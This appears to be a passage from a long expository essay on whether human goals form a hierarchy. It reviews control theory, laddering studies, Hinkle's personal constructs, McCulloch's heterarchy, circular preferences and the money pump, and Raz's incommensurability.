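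This ranking, like a ranking by abstraction, can differ from the order of means and ends. The model can't account for a man who tries to become more considerate so that his friend will keep cooking for him, unless its defender can identify a further "be" goal that the dinners serve.

### How the goals at the top change

Each level of a control hierarchy sets the reference values for the level below, so adding a level on top leaves the new level's own reference values unexplained. Powers ends this regress with an inherited control system that keeps certain biologically important variables, such as those affected by food and water, near values fixed by heredity. When these variables stay out of range, the error drives a process called reorganization, which changes the control hierarchy itself. In the usual version of the theory, the changes are random. They continue until the error disappears,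 and the person keeps whatever arrangement she has at that point.

Suppose the runner wants above all to be a serious athlete, and trains so hard that for months she eats and sleeps too little. She has no higher goal that could change this one. Reorganization keeps altering her control loops until, by chance, she mostly wants to run with her friends. She now eats and sleeps enough, so the alterations stop.

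The bodily variables change the runner's goal from outside her ordering of goals. A defender of the revision claim could instead put the inherited system at the top of the hierarchy, and Powers encourages this by saying that the highest goals are set where they are in order to control the bodily variables. But these variables are not above her goal in the sense of "higher" used here, because she never pursued athletics for the sake of her blood chemistry. She may know nothing about it, and she wouldn't have swapped athletics for something that regulated it better.

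This also makes reorganization a poor example of upward revision, because a shortage of sleep is not a goal, a desire or a means. It becomes a better example if she feels the shortage as a craving for rest and the craving changes what she wants to be. Powers also says we can't arbitrarily rule out any goal at the inherited level, even self-actualization. With no limits on what belongs at that level, the theory could fit any change in a person's highest goal, so it is safer to count only bodily variables that researchers can measure.

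In the preface to the same collection, Powers explains why life scientists took so long to accept control theory. He says that a scientist's system concept, which is at the top level of his hierarchy, forms out of her principles but also determines which principles belong in it. He calls this process "simultaneous mutual adjustment between levels". He says the system concept cannot change first, and that the whole system has to reorganize at once. His example is a change in beliefs, not in what someone wants, but it still shows lower levels helping to shape the top one.

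Carver and Scheier describe a slower kind of change. They add a second loop that compares a person's rate of progress with the rate she expects. If she falls short, she feels bad and usually tries harder. If she keeps falling short, the expected rate drifts downward until her progress feels acceptable. For example, a runner who expects to cut a minute a month from her ten-kilometre time but manages only twenty seconds may be content with that after a year.

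At this point she has changed how fast she expects to improve, but her goal is the same. Carver and Scheier also allow the goal to change, so she may settle for a slower time. Whether this is an upward revision depends on why she settles. If she has learned what her legs can do and adopts a more realistic plan for the sake of her health, a lower goal has changed to serve a higher one. If the time was a final goal and she settled for a slower one because she was tired of feeling like a failure, the revision was upward.

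The position of a goal should affect how easily it drifts. If a runner lets her weekly distance slip, her fitness falls, and the loop controlling fitness pushes the distance back up. Her highest goal has no loop above it to correct it this way. So a control hierarchy protects lower goals from drift better than higher ones, unless something other than a higher loop keeps the highest goal stable. This conclusion is inferred from how the loops are connected, not from experiments.

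In the psychologist Agnes Moors's goal-directed theory, a person whose situation doesn't match a goal can act on the situation, reinterpret it, or change or devalue the goal. Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026) turn the theory into equations in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*. In these equations, *v* is how much a person values a goal and *D* is how far the person is from it. If the person is certain of the situation, the resulting feeling is −*vD* when *D* is above zero and +*v* when *D* is zero.

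Suppose the runner aims for four runs a week, manages two, and values the goal at 3. Her feeling is −6. Running twice more would raise it to +3, and so would lowering her target to two. Valuing the goal at 1 instead of 3 would raise it to −2. The formula doesn't include whether the goal serves a higher one, so it would apply equally to a final goal. The simulations don't test any of this, because Hilpert and colleagues gave their agent one goal with a fixed target and value. In one task, for example, the agent had to throw a six and could not lower its target to a four.

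### Losing sight of why

Doing something can also remind a person why she is doing it. Höchli and colleagues describe how a behaviour can bring to mind a higher goal already connected to it. Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's action identification theory allows for a bigger change, in which someone absorbed in the details of an action forms a different idea of what it is for.

In *The Emergence of Action* (1984), Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues state the theory in three principles. People carry out an action under whichever description of it is uppermost in their minds. They prefer a comprehensive description, one that gives the action's reason or effect. When they can't keep the action going under that description, they fall back on a more detailed one. Someone who sets out to "cook a meal" may end up thinking about where the kettle is. She then tends to return to a comprehensive description,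 but it may not be the one she started with.

To test this, Wegner and colleagues gave decaffeinated coffee to 40 students who said they drank coffee daily. Some students had ordinary cups. Others had cups fixed to the top of a can full of rocks, which stood about 20 centimetres high and weighed half a kilogram. In a separate check, people with the awkward cups thought more about details such as swallowing. Each student then filled in a leading questionnaire, which suggested either that coffee makes people seek stimulation or that it makes them avoid it. Finally, the students listened to music on headphones and adjusted the volume themselves. Their average settings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

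| What the questionnaire suggested | Ordinary cup | Awkward cup |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee makes me seek stimulation | 4.22 | 5.47 |
| Coffee makes me avoid stimulation | 5.20 | 4.03 |

Students with awkward cups followed the suggestion, and the difference between their two groups was statistically significant. Students with ordinary cups tended to do the opposite, though not significantly. The theory gives no reason to expect this reversal, which makes the contrast between the cups look larger. With only 8 to 13 students in each group, the experiment is weak evidence on its own.

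These descriptions also aren't always goals. In action identification theory, one description is higher than another if a person does the first *by* doing the second. People gain weight by eating, but few of them eat for the sake of gaining weight. Wegner and colleagues also report telephone interviews with people who were getting married. A month before the wedding, they described it as expressing their love. The day before, they mentioned hiring a photographer and getting a special outfit. A month afterwards, they were more likely to describe it as "getting problems", which was presumably not why any of them had married.

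The volume settings are more informative, because the students acted on their new description. But the cup only made them less sure why they drank coffee, and the new idea came from a questionnaire. This would be a clear case of upward revision only if something about drinking the coffee had supplied the new goal.

### Subgoals and internal rewards

Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives a different account of how goals control one another, based on how people learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner estimates how much reward to expect from each situation and corrects the estimate when things go better or worse than expected. Leaving out the usual discount for delay, the correction depends on the reward prediction error:

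δ = *r* + *V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

Here *r* is the reward just received and *V* is the reward still expected. In 2009, Matthew Botvinick, Yael Niv and Andrew Barto proposed the hierarchical version as a model of human behaviour. It groups actions into subroutines, each with its own subgoal. Someone making coffee might have a subroutine for adding sugar, which ends when the sugar is in the cup.

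Reaching the subgoal produces an internal reward, or pseudo-reward, which trains only the subroutine for reaching it. The learner gets better at adding sugar, but this doesn't become a final goal. She keeps choosing to do it only while it leads to real reward, such as a drink she enjoys.

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested whether the brain computes prediction errors for subgoals in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Participants played a video game in which they steered a truck to pick up a package and deliver it to a house. On some trials the package jumped to a new place while the truck was on its way to it. Suppose the package starts 3 units from the truck and 7 from the house, then jumps to a point 5 units from each, so the whole journey is still 10 units long. If each unit travelled subtracts one point, the expected score for the delivery is −10 before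 and after the jump, and the overall prediction error is zero. But the expected score for the subgoal of reaching the package falls from −3 to −5, a prediction error of −2 that only a learner that tracks the subgoal should register.

After these jumps, electrodes on the participants' scalps recorded a response over the front of the head similar to the one that follows bad news about a reward. In brain scans, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that earlier research had linked to prediction errors, increased with the size of the setback.

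To check whether these responses meant only that the participants liked picking up packages, the researchers let them choose between two packages. They chose according to the length of the whole journey rather than the distance to the package. So they seem to have treated the package as a means, even though their brains responded to setbacks in reaching it.

Later studies give qualified support to the idea of separate levels. Diuk and colleagues (2013) used a gambling task that produced errors on two levels at once, and found separate signals for both in the ventral striatum and the ventral tegmental area, deeper regions involved in learning from reward. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues returned to the delivery task in 2019 and found that the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, also responded to good news about a subgoal. But when news about the subgoal and the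 overall goal came together, the response reflected only the overall goal.

These results are good evidence that people track progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards the goal it serves. They provide little evidence about whether people revise their ends, because the experimenters assigned both the goal (the delivery) and the subgoal (the package), and nothing in the tasks gave participants a reason to want anything else. The mathematics has the same limitation, since *r* comes from outside the learner. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, trained a simulated agent to shift its priorities among energy, safety and achievement, but they fixed the survival reward that guided those shifts.

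An experiment on revision would need to give a subgoal the chance to become more than a means to the higher goal. For example, people could make deliveries to a house every day for a month, after which the house would no longer need the package. If they still went out of their way to pick it up, picking it up would no longer be only a means. To show that they had also revised the higher goal, the researchers would need to find that people had changed what they counted as a successful delivery.

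## Whether people's goals form a tree

Powers, Carver and Scheier built levels into their models, so the models aren't evidence on whether people's goals come in levels. In 2002, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues described goal systems theory, which treats a person's goals and means as items in memory joined by links of varying strength. The links can form any pattern. As Talevich and colleagues summarize the theory, the pattern shows which goals a person pursues together, which conflict, and which she pursues separately. It also helps predict which goals will come to mind, or recede, when she thinks of another.

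The theory has names for three small patterns:

- Equifinality: several means serve one goal. The runner could get fit by running, swimming or cycling.
- Multifinality: one means serves several goals. Her run gets her fit and also calms her down.
- Counterfinality: a means serves one goal and harms another. Her late dinners keep up her friendships but cost her sleep.

Only multifinality is incompatible with a tree, because it puts two goals directly above the run. It doesn't create a loop, since fitness and calm both lead up to health. Counterfinality fits a tree, but a diagram whose arrows mean only "for the sake of" can't show the harm to the other goal.

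A defender of the tree could count the run twice, as "running to get fit" and "running to calm down", so that each has a single parent. Copying each goal once for every route from it to the top works for any network that has one top goal and no loops, but the number of copies grows quickly. If fitness and calm both serve health, and health serves a good life in two ways, by helping the runner work and by helping her look after her family, then the run has four routes to the top and must be counted four times. With ten such forks in a row, it would be counted 1,024 times.

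However, she laces her shoes only once, and a bad knee would end all four runs at once. If she prefers running to swimming because swimming doesn't calm her down, the copies also hide that reason. People don't seem to think of the copies as separate, either. In experiments published in 2007, Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Kruglanski found that people judged a means less effective for one goal after learning that it also served another. If "running to get fit" were a separate goal, learning that running is also calming shouldn't change how effective people think it is for fitness.

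So the structure claim is false as stated unless multifinality is very rare, and it seems to be common. In *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995) asked 51 American students why they would want to lose weight, and the students gave 2.9 separate lines of reasons on average. That number is probably a bit high, because the form had room for four and the researchers didn't check whether anybody wanted to lose weight. But even two would rule out a tree, in which each goal has only one goal directly above it.

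The revision claim can survive this, but it would be in trouble if people's goals also formed loops.

### Asking why, again and again

Much of the evidence on how people's goals connect comes from laddering interviews. Dennis Hinkle devised the method for his doctoral thesis in 1965, and Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman brought it into marketing in the 1980s. The interviewer starts with something concrete and asks "Why is that important to you?", then asks the same about each answer until the person has nothing to add. One airline passenger started with the type of aircraft and went on to more space, physical comfort, getting more done, accomplishment and finally self-esteem.

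The researchers then sort the answers into categories and count how often each category leads to each of the others. They draw the most common links as a map, usually with the most abstract goals at the top.

Interviewers can find multifinality this way if they look for it. *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited* (Kilwinger and van Dam, 2021) describes interviews with 31 Ugandan farmers about where they got their banana plants. If a farmer gave two reasons for something, the interviewer followed up both, which produced a forked ladder. Kilwinger and van Dam also warn that one interview covers only part of a person's web of reasons, and that researchers have no agreed rule for which links are too rare to include in the map.

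Loops are much harder to find, because interviewers ask only why each goal matters. They don't ask the passenger whether self-esteem helps her get more done. If she has just said that accomplishment matters to her because of self-esteem, she is unlikely to add that self-esteem matters because of accomplishment, since that would sound circular. In some versions of the interview, each answer also has to be more abstract than the one before.

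The weight-loss study shows how strongly the method is biased towards finding a hierarchy. Each student filled in up to four rows of three boxes, with arrows from one box to the next. If a student wrote one goal, then a second, then the first again, the researchers deleted the link back. Three boxes have no room for a longer loop, so no single row could contain a loop when the researchers counted the links.

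Pieters and colleagues then scored each goal for "abstractness", the share of its links in which it was the end rather than the means. Getting slimmer scored 0.08 and happiness 0.89. When they sorted the goals by this score, significantly more links ran up the order than down, and they concluded that the structure was strongly hierarchical. Their test statistic, 80.08 for 192 links, corresponds to 158 links up and 34 down.

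Some of that imbalance is automatic, because the links are sorted by scores calculated from those same links. Suppose six students say that A serves B, and four say that B serves A. A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.6, so B goes above A, and the six links count as running upward. The form adds to the effect, because a goal in the third box can only appear as an end, so whatever people think of last looks abstract. The study was therefore almost bound to find more links running upward than downward. Still, a split of 158 to 34 is probably too lopsided to be due to the sorting alone, and it's easy to believe that people want to be slim in order to be happy more often than the reverse.

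### Loops that appeared anyway

Even so, the group's map contained a loop, in which self-esteem, confidence and achievement each led to the next. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002) collected several such cases in *Means-End Relations*. In the same weight-loss data, almost as many answers led from self-esteem to physical appearance as the other way round. In a study of recycling, people wanted to avoid landfills to save the environment, and to save the environment to avoid landfills. In another study, the right clothing, feeling good and less uncertainty formed a loop. Since laddering is biased against answers like these, van Rekom and Wierenga take them as clear signs that the underlying network is partly symmetrical.

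This inference is reasonable for the group, but it may not hold for any individual. A loop of three goals takes four boxes, because the first goal must be repeated at the end. The students had three boxes, so the loop must have come from several rows, possibly filled in by several people. Suppose Ann wants self-esteem in order to be confident, Ben wants confidence in order to achieve things, and Carla wants to achieve things in order to have self-esteem. Combining their answers produces a circle even though none of them has circular goals.

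### Asking in both directions

To find out whether individuals have loops, van Rekom and Wierenga asked each person about every pair of goals twice, once in each direction.

For their first study they interviewed 20 Dutch students about what they wanted from an employer, and picked the 11 goals that students had most often named as ends. They then mailed 1,000 other students a questionnaire in the form of a grid, with the 11 goals listed down the side as possible means and along the top as possible ends. Students worked through it column by column, so they answered "does A lead to B?" and "does B lead to A?" at different times. In all, 136 students answered all 110 questions, two for each of the 55 pairs of goals.

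If a student's goals contain no loops, she can say yes to at most one question in each pair, or 55 in all. Students said yes about 81 times on average, so they must have said yes in both directions for an average of at least 26 of the 55 pairs.

Some pairs were far more one-sided than others, as these percentages of students who said yes show:

| Goals A and B | A is a means to B | B is a means to A |
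|---|---|---|
| Be motivated, perform properly | 96% | 94% |
| Perform properly, feel fine | 96% | 93% |
| Grow into a higher position, get far in your career | 94% | 54% |
| Learn something, satisfaction | 93% | 38% |
| Perform properly, get far in your career | 88% | 38% |

96% of students said that performing properly leads to feeling fine, and 93% said that feeling fine leads to performing properly, so at least 89% said both. The problem with Ann, Ben and Carla therefore does not arise here. But the students saw a clear direction in some pairs of goals. Most thought that good work gets you far in your career, and few thought that getting far makes you work well.

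### One student's answers

Besides counting the pairs that ran both ways, Van Rekom and Wierenga examined whether saying that A leads to B makes a student more likely to say that B leads to A. Here are one student's answers for four of the 11 goals, where 1 means that the goal on the left is a means to the goal at the top.

| | Feel fine | Personal development | Perform properly | Get far in your career |
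|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feel fine** | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Personal development** | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| **Perform properly** | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| **Get far in your career** | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

In three pairs of goals, each goal leads to the other: feeling fine and personal development, feeling fine and performing properly, and personal development and getting far. In two other pairs, only one goal leads to the other. The student sees no link between performing properly and getting far.

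Of the eight yes answers, six have a yes in the opposite direction and two have a no, which gives odds of 6 to 2, or 3. Of the four no answers, two have a yes in the opposite direction and two have a no, so the odds are 2 to 2, or 1. Dividing 3 by 1 gives an odds ratio of 3. Van Rekom and Wierenga's measure, ρ, is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. It is positive if a student leans towards symmetry and negative if she leans against it.

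In this table, the probability of a yes is 75% when the opposite answer is yes and 50% when it is no, so an odds ratio of 3 here means that a yes is 1.5 times as probable, not three times.

A ratio like this can also mislead, because the student may say yes a lot, or count almost anything as a way of feeling fine. The fair comparison is with other ways of filling in the table that keep the same number of yes answers in every row and column. There is only one other way for this small table, and it also has three two-way pairs. So the student shows no special tendency towards symmetry, though she does have loops, since any two-way pair is a loop.

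For the full tables, the model behind ρ adjusts for how often each goal serves as a means and as an end. Across the 126 students for whom the researchers could estimate it, ρ averaged 1.20. This is an odds ratio of 3.3, meaning the odds that a student called B a means to A were about 3.3 times as high if she also called A a means to B. Of these students, 56% leaned towards symmetry, 36% leaned against it and the rest were neutral. The scores varied so much (standard deviation 3.5) that the average doesn't describe a typical student.

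Van Rekom and Wierenga then compared the number of two-way pairs in each student's table with the numbers in 10,000 random tables that had the same row and column totals. The student in the example had 10 two-way pairs across all 11 goals, while the random tables averaged 8.84. A result of 10 or more would occur by chance 27% of the time, so her answers alone don't show that she had more two-way pairs than chance would produce.

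Fifteen students had said yes so often that only one table of answers fitted their totals, so their tables could not be compared with chance. These students averaged 47 two-way pairs out of 55. Of the remaining 121, ten had significantly more two-way pairs than chance would produce, though about six would pass such a test by luck. As a group, the 121 students had more two-way pairs than chance explains (*z* = 3.22, *p* = 0.001). The tendency seems real but slight, averaging about 0.3 of a standard deviation per student.

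Their second study, of what motivates employees at a Dutch software company, gave similar results. They interviewed 25 employees and chose 24 goals, such as making a profit, cooperating and satisfying the client. Asking about every pair would have taken 552 questions, so they split the goals across three questionnaires, with eight in each. All three groups tended towards symmetry, with average values of ρ from 1.56 to 2.30 (odds ratios from about 5 to 10).

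The 2002 report concluded that researchers should treat means and ends as connected points in a network and stop looking for a hierarchy. The journal version, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (van Rekom and Wierenga, 2007), concludes more cautiously that means-end relations are "not necessarily hierarchical" and that anyone who uses laddering should test the assumption that they are. The more cautious conclusion fits the results better, since more than a third of the students leaned toward a hierarchy.

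### What the students were agreeing to

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests, and 74% of the answers in the first study were yes. This could account for many of the two-way pairs, perhaps most of them. It is a weaker objection to the tendency towards symmetry, because the random tables had the same totals as the real ones, so a student who says yes to everything adds no evidence for that tendency.

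But a student might also say yes whenever two goals seem to belong together, which would produce more symmetry than the totals explain. Van Rekom and Wierenga nearly suggest this themselves. They treat means-end judgements as a kind of judgement about word meanings, and cite research showing that people treat even "is similar to" as partly one-sided, so that North Korea seems more similar to China than China does to North Korea. If the students were reporting which words go together, their answers are weak evidence of what they pursue. The one-sided pairs suggest that they were doing more than this. "Perform properly" and "get far in your career" surely go together, yet the answers differed by 50 percentage points depending on the direction.

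Only 14.6% of people responded to the first study, and those willing to fill in a grid of 110 boxes about their goals may well be unusual. But 59% of the software employees returned their questionnaires, after management endorsed the study, and their results pointed in the same direction. Non-response would matter only if the people who didn't respond had more hierarchical goals, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

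A more serious problem is that believing A helps to bring about B is not the same as pursuing A for the sake of B. Nearly all of the students thought that feeling fine helps a person perform properly. They were probably right, but hardly anyone wants to feel fine *in order to* perform properly. Most people would want to feel fine just as much if it made no difference to their work. So the questionnaire shows that students' beliefs about what helps what form loops, but not how many of their pursuits do. It could have helped to ask students whether they would care any less about A if it did nothing for B.

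*A hard look at hard laddering* (Phillips and Reynolds, 2009) reviewed research on whether means-end structures are hierarchical and considered how violations of laddering's assumptions might have affected the findings. Moving from an interview to a grid loses information about the occasion, so "feel fine" might mean feeling fine this morning or over a whole career.

A loop among goals can disappear once each goal is given a date. Suppose a runner keeps fit to run well and runs to keep fit. Tuesday's run serves Wednesday's fitness, which serves Thursday's run, and so on. Each goal serves a later one, so the chain never returns to where it began. The same is true of a student who feels fine, so works well, and so feels fine again.

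This reply probably accounts for many of the loops in these studies, but it raises two serious problems for the defender. The dated chain either has no top or, implausibly, makes whatever the runner happens to do last, such as a final jog, the purpose of her life. She also has one standing goal of being fit rather than a separate goal for each day, and if she relaxes her standard of fitness, she relaxes it for every later day at once.

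The goals people revise are usually standing goals like this, and standing goals can form loops. If the runner wants fitness and running each for the sake of the other, each goal is both higher and lower than the other. If she then changes her idea of fitness to suit her running, it is unclear whether that change fits the revision claim.

### Whether higher goals resist change

Hinkle's thesis contains the closest early test of the revision claim. He was a student of George Kelly, who thought that people understand the world through personal constructs, two-ended distinctions such as honest versus dishonest or reserved versus outgoing. According to the entry *Hinkle's theory of construct implications* in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, Hinkle got 10 constructs from each person by having them compare themselves with two people they knew. He then asked which end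 of each construct they would rather be at, and why. Their reasons gave him 10 more constructs, which he took to be higher, or "superordinate".

Each person then completed two grids. For the implications grid, Hinkle asked whether a change on one construct would probably cause a change on each of the others. For the resistance-to-change grid, he presented the constructs in pairs and asked which one the person would rather stay the same on if they had to change on one of the two.

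According to the encyclopaedia's entry on *Laddering*, Hinkle argued that the more superordinate a construct is, the more it resists change. This is much like the claim that only lower goals are changed for the sake of higher ones. If punctuality is one of a woman's ways of being considerate, and she has to choose between the two, we would expect her to give up punctuality.

However, the prediction is weaker than the revision claim. Higher constructs could resist change more on the whole and still sometimes give way to lower ones, which the revision claim rules out. People also predicted what they would prefer to keep, which may differ from what they would actually keep. And Hinkle asked what people are like rather than what they want. Someone could stay punctual but stop caring about it, or still want to be considerate but behave worse.

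Hinkle thought people resist a change that would leave them with fewer implications, because they can no longer learn anything from a construct without implications. On this account, a construct is hard to change because so much else is connected to it. Higher constructs would usually be harder to change, but a well-connected lower construct should be hard to change too.

Some evidence suggests that a goal's importance is more closely related to its connections than to its height. Van Rekom and Wierenga's students rated how important each goal was to them. The ratings had almost no correlation with a goal's level in the map from the interviews (−0.09), but a strong one with its total number of links in the questionnaire (0.74). "Get far in your career" was near the top of the map, yet students rated it the least important goal. These correlations are rough because there were only 10 or 11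 goals to compare, and importance isn't the same as resistance to change. Still, they suggest that if a person's higher goals turned out to be stable, their height might not be the reason.

Another difficulty is that Hinkle's higher constructs may not have been higher at all. In *Modeling hierarchical relationships in Hinkle's implications grid data*, Bell, Caputi and Miller (2016) went back to the 28 implications grids in the appendix to his thesis. Hinkle had noted that a hierarchy needs three implications: A implies B, B implies C, and A also implies C. If being punctual implies being reliable, and being reliable implies being trusted, then being punctual should imply being trusted. He never checked whether his grids met this condition.

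Bell and colleagues fitted a model that checks whether laddering leads upward. They counted how many of the laddered constructs each original construct implied in this transitive way, and how many of the original constructs each laddered one implied. If laddering does lead upward, the first number should be larger, but the two averages did not differ. They concluded that the constructs people reached by answering "why?" did not necessarily rank above the ones they started from. So even if the laddered constructs did resist change more, this would not show that constructs resist change because of their rank.

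Researchers in this tradition disagree about which constructs are higher. The encyclopaedia's entry on *Hierarchical construing* explains that when one construct implies another, Hinkle ranks the implied construct higher, while an earlier scheme by William Hays treats the implying construct as more important. Both views make some sense. If a shy man became outgoing, he might become popular, and popularity is plausibly why he would want to be outgoing. But if a kind man became cruel, he would stop being patient with his children. In that case, the change starts with the broader trait.

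In Hinkle's scheme, a change in a lower construct normally produces a change in a higher one. When the shy man becomes outgoing, he also becomes popular, because popularity depends on being outgoing. What he wants has stayed the same, so this is not upward revision.

### How far everyday aims serve larger ones

In 1995, Kennon Sheldon and Tim Kasser measured how well a person's goals fit together, but not what shape they make. People listed their personal strivings, things they typically try to do, such as "keep my temper" or "get to know new people". They then rated how much success in each striving would help bring about several possible futures, such as having close relationships or being financially successful. Sheldon and Kasser called the overall amount of help vertical coherence. People also rated how much the strivings helped one another, which gave a score for horizontal coherence.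 Both kinds of coherence tended to go with greater wellbeing.

Vertical coherence is, in one way, a measure of how hierarchical someone's goals are. A person whose daily strivings do nothing for any larger aim gets a low score, and the idea that small goals serve big ones is wrong for her. Because people differ in vertical coherence, it is hard to reconcile with the view that every goal below the top must serve something above it.

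But a high score is no evidence that a person's goals form a tree. In a tree, each striving serves only one higher goal. Suppose people rate how much each of their strivings helps each of six possible futures, on a scale from 0 to 6. If each of a woman's strivings helps one future as much as possible and does nothing for the other five, her average rating is 1. If each striving helps all six futures moderately, say at 3, her average is 3, even though her goals don't form a tree.

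The vertical ratings can't reveal loops either, because they go only one way. A woman might strive to get to know new people for the sake of close relationships, and find that her close friends introduce her to new people. The horizontal ratings go both ways, so two strivings can be rated as helping each other or as getting in each other's way. When two strivings conflict, neither is above the other, so their place in the hierarchy doesn't settle which should yield.

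## Conflict between goals at the same level

Suppose again that a friend invites the runner to dinner on a running night. If the conflict claim is true, a goal above both determines whether she runs or goes to dinner. For that to happen, she must pursue both running and dinners for the sake of some third goal, one of them must serve that goal better that night, and she must choose it for that reason. Whether a higher goal can settle the conflict depends partly on what the two goals conflict over.

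### What stops a person from having both

*Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes two kinds of conflict between personal goals. In a resource conflict, a person lacks the time, money or energy for both goals. In an inherent conflict, the goals or the ways of reaching them are incompatible.

A higher goal can often settle a resource conflict. Gorges and Grund describe someone who wants to go to Jane's party and to help Tom move, both to stay in touch with friends, but can only do one. If she saw Jane last week and hasn't seen Tom since spring, helping Tom serves that goal better.

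A shared goal can also determine how to divide a resource between two others. Suppose the runner has four spare hours a week for running or extra sleep, and wants both only for her health. Successive hours of running would add 10, 6, 3 and 1 units of health, and successive hours of sleep would add 8, 5, 4 and 2. She does best with two hours of each, which adds 29 units. If the choice were between running and dinners with friends, she couldn't make this calculation, because she doesn't have dinner for the sake of her health and has no obvious unit for comparing an hour with friends to an hour of running.

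Gorges and Grund's example of an inherent conflict is a manager who tries to be friends with her staff while evaluating their performance. Extra time wouldn't help her. If she wants both only so that the team works well, she can keep whichever helps the team's work more. But if she wants her staff's friendship for its own sake, she can't settle the conflict that way. Only five of the 35 studies dealt explicitly with inherent conflicts, so psychologists know much less about them.

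Philosophers have been more interested in conflicts between values that have no common measure. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who could either join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. He couldn't do both, so this was also an inherent conflict. He may well have had a goal above both, such as doing the right thing, but the choice was hard because he couldn't use that goal to work out how much of his mother's happiness a small contribution to the war was worth.

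### McCulloch's circle

In 1945 the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, argued that a nervous system could settle conflicts between goals without ranking them on any scale. He explained the argument more simply in a 1952 talk, *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Purposive behaviour depends on closed circuits, in which the result of an act feeds back and affects what the animal does next.
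2. When two acts are incompatible, the animal can choose one because the circuit for that act inhibits the circuit for the other. The first act then dominates the second.
3. Take three acts, A, B and C, no two of which are compatible. Let A dominate B, and let B dominate C.
4. That leaves A and C. If A inhibits C, the acts form a hierarchy, with A first, B second and C last.
5. If C inhibits A instead, they form a circle. A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A.
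6. To put the acts on a scale of value, we would have to give each one a number, with the higher number going to the act that dominates. For the circle this requires *v*(A) > *v*(B) > *v*(C) > *v*(A), so *v*(A) would have to be greater than itself.

McCulloch called the circular arrangement a heterarchy and calculated that six nerve cells were enough to produce one. He also noted that the wiring of a hierarchy can be drawn on a page without any wires crossing, while the circle needs either one crossing or a doughnut-shaped surface. The argument doesn't depend on this difference in wiring, because the inequality in the last step already rules out a scale.

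He reported that a hundred male rats, all deprived of food and sex for the same period, would prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. He had seen the same circular pattern himself when he asked people to compare three rectangles divided in different ways. He gave few details of either study, so his evidence is much weaker than his logical argument.

A rat that chooses food over sex is not eating for the sake of sex, so a circle of preferences is not a loop of means and ends, and it does not refute the claim that goals form a hierarchy of means and ends. The claim that only lower goals are changed for the sake of higher ones is harder to defend, because every conflict between two acts has a winner that is not chosen for the sake of a higher goal. This is true even in McCulloch's hierarchy, where A inhibits B and C. He says that organisms do not value such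 ends as means to anything else.

A defender of the hierarchy could add a fourth goal, such as survival, on top, but would need to explain why food's score for survival changes depending on whether the alternative is sex or avoiding a shock. If each option had a fixed score and the rat chose the higher one, its choices could never form a circle.

### Whether circles are mistakes

People who choose in circles may just be making errors. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time. If she makes each of the three choices once, she will produce a circle about 9% of the time. Someone choosing at random would do so 25% of the time. A single circle is therefore weak evidence that someone's preferences are circular, and the interesting cases are people who repeatedly choose in the same circle.

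In 1969, Amos Tversky looked for people with circular preferences using gambles that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. Some students chose the larger prize when two gambles had nearly the same odds, but the better odds when the odds were further apart, so their preferences formed a circle. But Tversky had picked his eight main participants from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to choose this way. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that most data of this kind fit people whose rankings change from moment to moment but never contain a circle, so stable circular preferences are probably uncommon.

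A different reply is that circular preferences are irrational, whether or not people have them. The standard argument is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Suppose the runner prefers a run to a film, a film to a dinner, and a dinner to a run, and would pay £1 to get the one she prefers in each pair. She has a place on a group run, and a trader offers her three swaps:

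| Swap | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run | A dinner | £1 |
| 2 | The dinner | A film | £2 |
| 3 | The film | The run | £3 |

She now has the run she started with and £3 less. After ten rounds she would be £30 poorer.

She can avoid some of this by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows that the trader will make these three offers and will leave if she refuses one. At the second offer, she can see that if she takes the film, she will then swap it for the run, which she likes less than the dinner she already has. So she refuses. She has paid £1 for a dinner she preferred to a run, which is hardly exploitation. But in 2000 Wlodek Rabinowicz described a different series of offers that a trader could use to exploit even someone who looks ahead.

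The money pump gives people at most a reason not to have circular preferences. It doesn't show that they lack them, just as the harm from smoking doesn't show that nobody smokes. Evolution might have removed circular preferences if they were harmful enough, but the money pump requires a trader who knows an animal's preferences and charges for each swap, and few animals meet one. McCulloch saw no reason to expect a hierarchy to help survival more than a circle, though he had no data on the question.

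The conflict claim would not follow even if the runner's preferences were perfectly ordered. She might consistently prefer runs to films and films to dinners simply because she likes them in that order. An economist could assign the three activities the numbers 3, 2 and 1, but those numbers would only describe her preferences and wouldn't be a further goal that she runs to achieve.

### Options that are neither better nor equal

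McCulloch's animal has a definite preference between any two options. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz considered people who don't, and argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. One of his examples is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

The usual argument for this is the small-improvement argument:

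1. For a particular person, the legal career is not better than the musical one, and the musical career is not better than the legal one.
2. The legal career with an extra £500 a year is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra £500 is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one.
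5. So the two original careers are not equally good.

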